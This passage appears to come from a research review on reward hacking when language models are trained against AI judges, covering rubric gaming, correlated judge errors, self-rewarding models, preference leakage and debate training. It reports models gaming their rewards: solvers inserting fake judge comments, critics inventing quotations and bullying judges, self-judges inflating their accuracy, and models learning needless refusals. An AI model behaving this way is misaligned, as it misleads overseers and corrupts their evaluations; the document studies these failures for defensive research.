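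Wang planned two comparisons to separate the effect of a judge's skill from that of its lead over the model being trained. In one, the smaller model trained against the 3-billion-weight Qwen judge and the larger model against the 7-billion-weight one. The smaller judge had less skill but a bigger lead, because its model was so much weaker. If the lead were what mattered, the smaller judge's fooled fraction should have risen no faster than the larger judge's. Instead, it reached 0.3 after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the larger judge, and ended at 0.82, compared with 0.41. The second comparison also suggested that the lead was not what mattered.

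Even so, the 12 pairings can't settle whether skill or lead better predicts the fooled fraction. Wang calculated the lead as the judge's skill, on a log-odds scale, minus a number that depends only on the trained model. Because there were only two trained models, skill and lead rise and fall together in most of the comparisons. The correlation with the fooled fraction was −0.69 for skill and −0.30 for lead, but the uncertainty interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0. Many pairings also share a judge or a model, so the data contain less information than 12 separate experiments would.

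The design also provides little evidence about the case that worries Kenton and colleagues most, in which the model is more capable than its judge. Only one judge was smaller than the model it scored, and it could solve about as many problems (58.5% compared with 61%). Separating the two accounts would require more trained models, including some that are clearly better than their judges.

Wang cites a study of creative writing by Raychev and colleagues (2025), in which the size of the reward model mattered most, even when the reward model was already far larger than the model being trained. This result favours the second account, and creative writing is closer to fiction than school mathematics is. However, Wang also cites work in which models still exploited more accurate mathematics judges, especially fine-tuned ones, and therefore limits the finding about skill to general-purpose judges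 with no extra training.

### Satisfying the rubric while quality falls

A detailed rubric should leave the judge less room for error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric can fail. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria and still be poor.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and gpt-oss-120b the strong one. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as a reference panel. The researchers measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the training judge had just begun to credit.

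With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. If a criterion says that a ferry story should explain why the service is closing and show what the deckhand will do next, a judge might give credit for a story that does only one of these, infer something the story never says, or accept a passage on roughly the right topic. Each of these three kinds of mistake made up about a third of the 53,447 cases, and the proportions barely changed during training.

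Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with 14 and 32 billion weights against the weak judge in medicine. At all three sizes, the share of undeserved new credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. This is some evidence that the judge's skill matters more than its lead over the model being trained, although the researchers didn't design the experiment to test that.

The strong judge did not prevent the second failure. When the panel compared the trained medical model's answers with the original model's using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three judges compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings without the rubrics changed as follows:

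| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely cause is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell slightly. Answers became longer and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and the researchers have not yet tested whether changing the weights would fix the problem.

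The same thing could easily happen in fiction. A rubric can give points for a farewell, a storm and a description of the engine room, and a model can earn them all by including all three. The story could still be dull, and a rubric that covered every way it could be dull would be much harder to write.

No human readers compared the two models' answers, so the finding depends on trusting the panel more without a rubric than with one. That is easier to accept because the panel preferred the shorter answers, whereas judges often favour longer ones. A stronger training judge also reduced the decline in overall quality, from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science and by more than half in medicine.

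Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to tell when training against a weak judge has stopped helping. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest rubric score. But the gap only measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it wouldn't reveal that the rubric leaves out something important.

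Developers can look for such omissions before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In the paper's method, one model writes a bad answer that satisfies the whole rubric, and another revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. The repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 training comparisons. They can cover only faults that the first model finds and a second judge recognises, so a fault that both miss would remain.

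### When a panel of judges helps

Suppose a story about a ferry deserves a 6, but judges that favor stories with the sound of a ferry's horn give it a 9. The table shows four ways of combining three judges' scores.

| Method | One judge overrates the story (6, 6, 9) | All three overrate it (9, 9, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 9 |
| Median | 6 | 9 |
| Lowest score | 6 | 9 |
| Average minus half the variance | 6 | 9 |

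The last three methods remove the error completely when only one judge makes it. When all three judges make the same error, their scores agree perfectly, so no way of combining the scores can reveal a problem.

Early experiments with conventional reward models had mixed results. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a larger reward model as the standard of quality. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or lowering the score when the models disagreed, prevented any decline in quality when they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers.

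In reinforcement learning, these methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final model noticeably worse.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences instead of labels from a larger model and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Its reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but their scores differed more once a model had trained against one of them. Combining five reward models therefore helped, and it helped more when the five had been pretrained separately. When the researchers used five separately pretrained reward models to pick the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% when they used a single reward model.

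But some habits spread because all five reward models scored them highly. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant, but roughly 50% of the model's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made mistakes less likely but the summaries less useful. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that all five reward models may make the same errors on texts unlike any in their training data.

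### Shared errors among language-model judges

Judges from different companies might seem more independent than reward models trained on the same data. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven model families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then k judges provide about as much information as

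k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

In Kohli's test of a nine-judge panel, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

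More capable judges may share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels of judges on pairs of responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

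Adding weaker judges made the panel more varied but not always more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 judges, from small open models to leading ones, was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the three leading models were much less accurate (68.0%), and the mixed panel did better (71.3%). A varied panel seems most useful where no single judge is very good, which may well be true of fiction.

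These studies measured panels on fixed texts. Training also rewards a model for exploiting any errors the judges share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on the average of its own verdict and those of three models from other developers. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then fell while the panel's reward kept rising.

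The invented-policy trick suggests how this could happen with written answers. It worked on the Qwen3 judge used in training, on gpt-oss-120b and on GPT-4.1, so a panel of these three would probably have approved many of the refusals.

Developers can try to estimate the shared error and subtract it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and hidden influences, such as a bias toward longer answers, that affect several judges at once. It separates the two using the correlations between judges' scores, which reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks.

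One version of the method assumes by default that whatever the judges agree on most strongly is quality. If their strongest shared preference is for polished machine prose, the method could mistake polish for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the assumption against a small set of texts rated by people when it is in doubt.

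## How rewarded habits spread to other prompts and later models

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit that a judge rewards on some prompts can appear on others that the judge never scored. The habit can also reach a later model if developers train it on text the earlier model wrote. When a model judges its own writing, training it to write also changes how it judges, so it can become increasingly confident in its own mistakes.

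### From scored prompts to new ones

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied how rewarded habits spread to new prompts in 814 training runs. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the answer had a better than even chance of being accepted. In each run, they trained a model with GRPO on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

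The reward came from an answer key in some runs and from a language-model judge in others. The judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing the key. With a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models learned to answer almost everything. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only about 35% of answers. For Llama, an answer then needed a probability above 0.98. The judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96.

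The training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Before training, Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. Llama had also correctly named the capitals of 187 other former states. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of these, including the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still answered nearly all the questions about present-day countries.

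GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why a few verdicts can matter so much. Suppose seven of Llama's eight answers to the question about the Roman Republic are "Rome" and one is "I don't know". The advantage for "I don't know" is −2.65 if the judge accepts "Rome" and +2.65 if it rejects it. In the second case, training makes "I don't know" more likely for this question and probably for others that the model processes in a similar way.

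Part of the loss came from strictness alone. Yue and Vance trained other models with the answer key but rejected correct answers at random, until the models said "I don't know" as often as those trained by the strict judges. These Llama models refused to name about half of the former-state capitals they had known. To find out what the judge's particular choices added, the researchers had to change only those choices.

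### Changing twelve verdicts

They copied the rejections of another strict judge, Mistral-Nemo-12B, into a fixed list and trained new models on it without a judge. They then set the verdicts on the 12 known former-state answers by hand. The table gives the share of other former-state capitals that the models knew before training but refused to give afterward.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
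|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is an average of only two runs, and some pairs differed a lot. With none of the 12 rejected, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other refused 54%. But for both models, every run with all 12 rejected lost more than every run with none rejected.

The researchers repeated the test with a more lenient list, which accepted as many answers as the answer key. Llama refused 5% of the capitals when the list accepted the 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them, averaged over three runs per list. This is strong evidence that the 12 verdicts caused the loss, because the two lists were otherwise the same.

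Training also turned a judge's tendency into almost a rule. A strict OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama models trained on its scores refused 89% and 5%, respectively. So they withheld many answers about former states that the judge would have accepted, and still gave many about present-day states that it would have rejected.

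A developer could cause this problem without choosing an extreme threshold. When the Qwen and Mistral judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the Llama models trained on their scores still refused to name 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals, though single runs ranged from 10% to 68%. With two other judges at the same leniency, Llama refused only 3% and 7%.

### Why ordinary measurements missed the loss

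Training had mostly changed whether the models answered, rather than removing their ability to name the capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented the trained models from producing "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states where it had declined to answer, and Qwen for 90%.

Models that learn to refuse can also lose knowledge. On the NQ-open dataset, the answer key marked more than a third of correct answers wrong because they didn't match its short reference texts. In four of the six Qwen training runs on this dataset, the model ended up saying "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, those models were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the model before this training.

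Having judges vote did not stop the trained models from refusing questions about former-state capitals. The researchers let five judges vote and made the panel as strict as the single judges. The panel rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the models trained on its verdicts refused to answer for 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known. The judges came from different developers, but when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too.

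A developer tracking the usual figures would also have missed the loss. Per 100 new questions, models trained by strict judges refused to answer 25.5 questions they knew the answer to, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections, at the same overall rate of "I don't know". The totals were almost equal, but strict judging had concentrated the refusals on certain kinds of question.

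To find such a gap, a developer has to think of the right kinds of question and count refusals separately for each. Yue and Vance suggest checking, before training, which kinds of answer the judge rejects even though the untrained model gives them consistently. This led them to a second affected category, questions asking which country a place is in. Models trained by strict judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly almost every time. The rate was 42% after random rejections and 3% after training on the answer key.

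### Which habits carry over

Many of the judges' errors did not spread at all. Yue and Vance measured how much of each kind of error's effect on the training questions carried over to new ones, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none.

| What the reward did | Share of the effect on new questions |
|---|---|
| Rejected correct answers in no visible pattern | About 0 |
| Accepted particular wrong answers that other judges would not | 0.09 |
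| Rejected the correct answers that a strict judge doubted | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected most correct answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A model can't reuse a wrong answer it learned for one question on a different question, but it can recognise a type of question and make any answer longer. The judges' knowledge also carried over poorly. Even when the judge was the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, its knowledge led to only about one extra corrected answer per hundred new questions.

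By the same reasoning, habits of style should spread easily in fiction, since a story about a ferry and a story about a divorce can both end on a short, wistful sentence. If a judge usually gave low scores to stories with unresolved endings, the trained model might also stop writing that kind of story, even though it still could.

Yue and Vance have not tested this. Their models were small and gave answers a few words long, and a KL penalty kept the models close to their starting versions. They tried to extend the work to longer answers, but two judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in particular categories, so the researchers trained no models on that task. Training also doesn't always cause the loss of a category. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge at its normal threshold, the trained models did not refuse to name any of the capitals they had known.

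### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a habit of style spread in ChatGPT as the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at first, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

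ChatGPT then offered users a choice of personalities. The prompt for one of them, Nerdy, told the model to be playful and avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so its average response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT. The remaining third of the mentions came from conversations without that personality.

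OpenAI compared responses its models had written during reinforcement learning, matching those that contained the creature words with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the responses with the words. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it also tracked how often the words appeared without the prompt.

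These are the links in OpenAI's explanation, with the evidence it gives for each:

| Link | Evidence | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | It scored responses with them higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked | Measured |
| The reward made the words more common in Nerdy responses | Mentions rose during training | Rise measured, cause inferred |
| The habit spread to other prompts | Mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion | Rise measured, cause inferred |
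| The words entered GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | A search found many examples | Measured |
| Those examples made GPT-5.5 use the words more | GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality | Rise measured, cause inferred |

A habit can increase by the same proportion in two settings and still be much more common in one of them. If mentions tripled from 2% to 6% of Nerdy responses, they might triple from 0.02% to 0.06% of other responses. The habit would be hard to notice at that rate in a sample of conversations, but many people would encounter it if the model had hundreds of millions of users.

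OpenAI does not report comparing models trained with and without the Nerdy reward, or models fine-tuned on data with and without the creature words. These comparisons could have tested the inferred links. The explanation is still plausible, because the reward favored the creature words and they also appeared in the models' outputs and the later training data. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so it could have learned the habit from the faulty reward as well as from the data.

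OpenAI also doesn't say how it produced the "reward signal", which could have come from a language-model judge, a conventional reward model or some other method. The case is therefore evidence about how a rewarded habit can spread, but only indirect evidence about judges.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

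The length of that list suggests that the habit was hard to define. OpenAI first looked for two words and later found a family of related ones, while most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. A developer can filter out a word once someone has noticed it, but a habit such as ending every story with a reconciliation would be much harder to remove this way.

### How reused text can amplify a habit

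A small calculation shows how reusing a model's outputs can make a habit more common with each new model. Suppose 2% of a model's stories end with the sound of the ferry's horn. For each prompt, the developer has the model write four stories, keeps the one the judge scores highest, and fine-tunes the next model on the chosen stories. If the judge always prefers a story with the horn, and each new model exactly reproduces the mix of stories in its training data, the share grows like this:

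| Model | Stories that end with the horn |
|---|---|
| Original | 2% |
| Second | 8% |
| Third | 28% |
| Fourth | 73% |

Three rounds of choosing from four stories have the same effect here as one round of choosing from 64. If the developer had picked stories at random, the share would have stayed near 2%. Growth would be slower in practice, because the example exaggerates the judge's preference and leaves out text from other sources. But each new model starts with the habit, and its developers may take it for the model's normal style.

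Researchers have begun to study the fine-tuning step separately. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) had a small Qwen model answer thousands of ordinary prompts under an instruction that combined the opening of the Nerdy prompt with a demand to mention goblins. Only the answers that mentioned goblins were kept as training data for experiments on how a behaviour taught in one context spreads to others. The set-up involves no reward, so it can isolate a link that OpenAI had to infer.

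### Models that reward themselves

Moonshot's Kimi K2 learned partly from its own judgments of its writing. The best-known early version of this idea comes from researchers at Meta and New York University. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate an answer. They then repeated the following steps:

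1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The researchers pair the best answer with the worst and train the model to prefer the best.

The last step used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without fitting a separate reward model. The improved model then wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

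| Version | Agreement with human rankings when judging | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-judging | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1.0 |
| After one round | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1.4 |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2.3 |

The last column gives the average length relative to the first version. GPT-4 picked the winners, and judges often favour longer answers, so length may explain some of the gain. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which version had written them, and saw the same trend. Their scoring instructions gave one of the five points to answers clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, so the model was also rewarded for sounding like an assistant.

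The experiment showed that a model could improve at both answering and judging over two rounds. The researchers speculated that the judging improved because the model had become better at following instructions in general. They expected the gains to level off and left open whether longer training would lead to reward hacking.

### When self-judging goes wrong

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested this on school mathematics problems, where the researcher could check the model's verdicts against an answer key. Qwen3-4B answered the problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers without seeing the key, and trained on those verdicts using DPO. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

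A control run used the same method but based its rewards on the correct answers. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the model did not grade its own answers noticeably more leniently. This shows that the self-assigned reward caused the inflation. A separate Gemma judge also accepted more of the model's wrong answers, 76% before the self-reward training and 92% afterwards.

The problem was much smaller when the model could write out its reasoning. It then started at 84% accuracy, and the share of answers it accepted ended only about 9 percentage points above the share that were correct. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right can overrate its answers less, but no such limit can be calculated for stories.

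Training on self-assigned rewards can also collapse, meaning the model gets worse and does not recover. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), three methods of this kind collapsed on both mathematics datasets tested. When the model's answers to a question were used to supervise its answers to a rephrased version, and vice versa, training collapsed on only one of the two datasets.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) looked for the cause of collapse in small neural networks. Collapse required a change to the network that could shift its answers to all questions together. Weakening this shared influence kept the networks stable, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In the ordinary networks, collapse also became more likely as the number of questions grew. If large language models behave the same way, the shared influence that lets a habit spread from one prompt to another could also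 make self-judging unstable.

By contrast, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved that repeated rounds can overcome a weak initial model, because its influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But the reward in their proof is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its own output, so a more probable answer gets a higher reward whether or not it is better.

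The formula for the best response to a reward, applied here with a KL coefficient of 1, squares each output's probability in every round, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model ends a story with a reunion 60% of the time and a parting 40% of the time. The probability of a reunion rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two, and 96% after three. The model becomes very consistent even though the process never tests which ending readers prefer.

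The guarantees are also hard to apply to long texts, because they assume that the model gives a reasonable probability to its most likely response. Even if a model gives each token of its most likely 1,000-token story a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole story is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. Fu and colleagues explain how a model can come to agree with itself, and that agreement is useful when the model's first choice is usually right.

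Yue and Vance found a stable way for a model to supply its own rewards on factual questions. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". On new questions, the trained models scored 0.2 points out of 100 below models trained on the real answer key. When asked for the capitals of former states, they refused to answer only about a tenth of the questions whose answers they had known.

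This method works best when the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. On one dataset, Qwen was overconfident and scored 3.4 points lower than with the real key. The substitute key was also fixed before training, so the model couldn't make it more lenient as it learned. Fiction has no obvious equivalent, since 32 stories on the same prompt would all be different.

### When the judge is related to the trained model

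Many developers fine-tune a model on text written by a stronger one, then use the stronger model or a closely related one as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a judge favours the model trained on that text. Such a bias would differ from ordinary self-preference because the judge is scoring another model's writing.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers and had the original writers judge the resulting "student" models against one another. For each student, the leakage score compares its win rate under its own teacher, W(own), with its win rate under the other student's teacher, W(other):

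leakage = (W(own) − average of the two win rates) / (average of the two win rates)

The researchers then averaged the two students' results. If each student won 60% of comparisons when its own teacher was the judge and 40% when the other teacher was, the leakage score would be (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

The score was 23.6% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for those of Llama and Gemini, and close to zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends on the models involved. Because the score only compares judges with each other, a high score means that at least one judge was biased or that the two had different tastes, but it doesn't show which was closer to human readers.

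The leakage was weaker when the judge was only a relative of the teacher:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row is relevant to the goblin case. Researchers trained a Mistral model on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini, then trained a second Mistral model on the first one's answers. When the original teacher acted as judge, it favoured the second Mistral model almost as strongly as the first. This is experimental evidence that the features a judge favours can pass through two rounds of generated text, although the experiment did not track any single habit.

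The judges could not reliably identify their students' writing when asked. But a small classifier identified which of three students wrote a response 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the students had kept recognisable traces of their teachers. When the researchers used another model to strip the responses of their style but keep the content, leakage between the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest for mathematics and higher for writing and programming.

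Developers can't easily avoid the problem by mixing in other data. Leakage rose steadily with the share of text that came from the related model, with no clear level below which it disappeared. A developer may not know the share, since many companies don't disclose what they trained their models on.

Training on a model's verdicts passed on much less than training on its text. When Li, Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini only to choose between existing responses, and trained the Mistral models on those choices using DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%. Reinforcement learning with a judge may have a larger effect, because a model trained with GRPO keeps writing new responses, whereas the responses in this experiment were fixed in advance.

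## Rewards designed to be harder to exploit

A habit that has spread to other prompts or reached a later model is hard to remove, so developers would rather not reward it in the first place. Larger judges and panels of judges have not reliably prevented this, and neither did a KL penalty in one study. In most of those experiments, the same judge applied the same criteria throughout training, which gave the model plenty of time to find flaws in both. Researchers have therefore tried adding an opponent that looks for faults in each output, changing the criteria during training, and attacking the rubric before training.

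### Debate training

In the method that Kenton and colleagues tested on competition mathematics, one model plays two roles, a solver and a critic, under different prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, then argues that the solution is wrong.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
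4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

Training updates the model on both rewards. A solver trained alone can gain by hiding a mistake, but here the critic can win by pointing it out. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore accept that the critic may argue dishonestly, as long as pressure from the critic leads to better first answers.

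The researchers compared three sources of reward by the highest accuracy each model reached on new problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 2.1 points of the 4.7-point accuracy gap between training against the judge alone and training with the correct answers, or roughly 45%. With debate, accuracy also stayed close to its peak as training continued, whereas it fell with the judge alone. This stability is more useful than the two extra points because the judge's score doesn't show when to stop training.

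The solver that trained alone learned to add comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of its solutions included such comments. The judge's visible explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that trained with a critic did not pick up this habit, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

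### How the critic manipulated the judge

Some of the critic's arguments were useful, such as those that pointed out a step the solver had skipped. Others relied on bold text, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" error. One version of the prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training the critic rarely did, because it received a higher reward when the solver lost.

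In early experiments without a length limit, the critic began writing much longer arguments and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then penalised arguments longer than a set limit of between 50 and 150 words, but left the critic's private reasoning unlimited. The limit kept training stable, but it may have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the developer adds a restriction like this. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier mathematics, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false criticisms.

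The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. It often invented quotations or falsely said that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver answer the criticism restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the ordinary judge. The extra turn made no difference when the judge was not weakened.

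Debate also makes training slower. The researchers had to cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of the usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Using an existing model as a fixed critic would have been simpler, but it worked no better than the judge alone in preliminary experiments.

This study did not test debate on open-ended work, where it may be much less effective. A judge can check a disputed line of algebra, but it has only its own taste to go on when a critic says the ending of the ferry story is unearned. Kenton and colleagues warn that the judge may struggle to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. Even in mathematics, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions. A critic that knows what is wrong with a story might also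 be slow to learn how to convince a judge of it.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks by comparing its results with the verdicts of a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. That would be informative, but some human checks would still be necessary, because the invented-policy trick in the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues fooled both the judge used in training and the larger reference judge.

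### Checking the critic's claims

Emphatic language doesn't help a critic if its claims are tested independently. In *RLAC*, short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic names one specific error that the writing model's output probably contains, and an external tool checks whether the error is there. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writing model gets 0. If not, the rewards are reversed.

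The method can replace a long list of checks with a single well-chosen one, because an output meets all its criteria only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail. If one of the 30 claims in a biography is false, checking one claim at random finds it one time in 30. A critic that has learned where the writing model tends to make mistakes should find it far more often. As the writing model corrects one kind of mistake, the critic has to look for another.

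Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others. A tool called FactScore checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
| Conventional reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
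| Check of every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC needed less than a fifth as many checks as the method that tested every claim. Its biographies also contained slightly fewer correct claims, so some of its lead in accuracy may come from saying less. FactScore supplied both the rewards and the final results, so the experiment couldn't reveal errors in FactScore.

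For computer code, the critic proposes a test that the program might fail, and running the program shows whether it does. With both starting models, RLAC had the highest average score of the methods compared, using 9% of the training data.

A developer could use the same approach for parts of a story. A program can count the words, and a tool might be able to confirm that the deckhand's name changes halfway through. But no tool can establish that the ending is dull. If a language model judged the ending, the reward would again depend on a judge's opinion.

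### Adding criteria one at a time

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, kept the judge and changed what it rewarded. Training starts with one criterion, such as a coherent plot, and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the other half equally, so with five criteria, each of the earlier four has a weight of 0.125.

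The researchers chose to add a new criterion after 100 steps based on runs in which they trained models on single criteria. The models kept improving on their criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The new criterion is meant to shift the training pressure before the model overdoes the old one.

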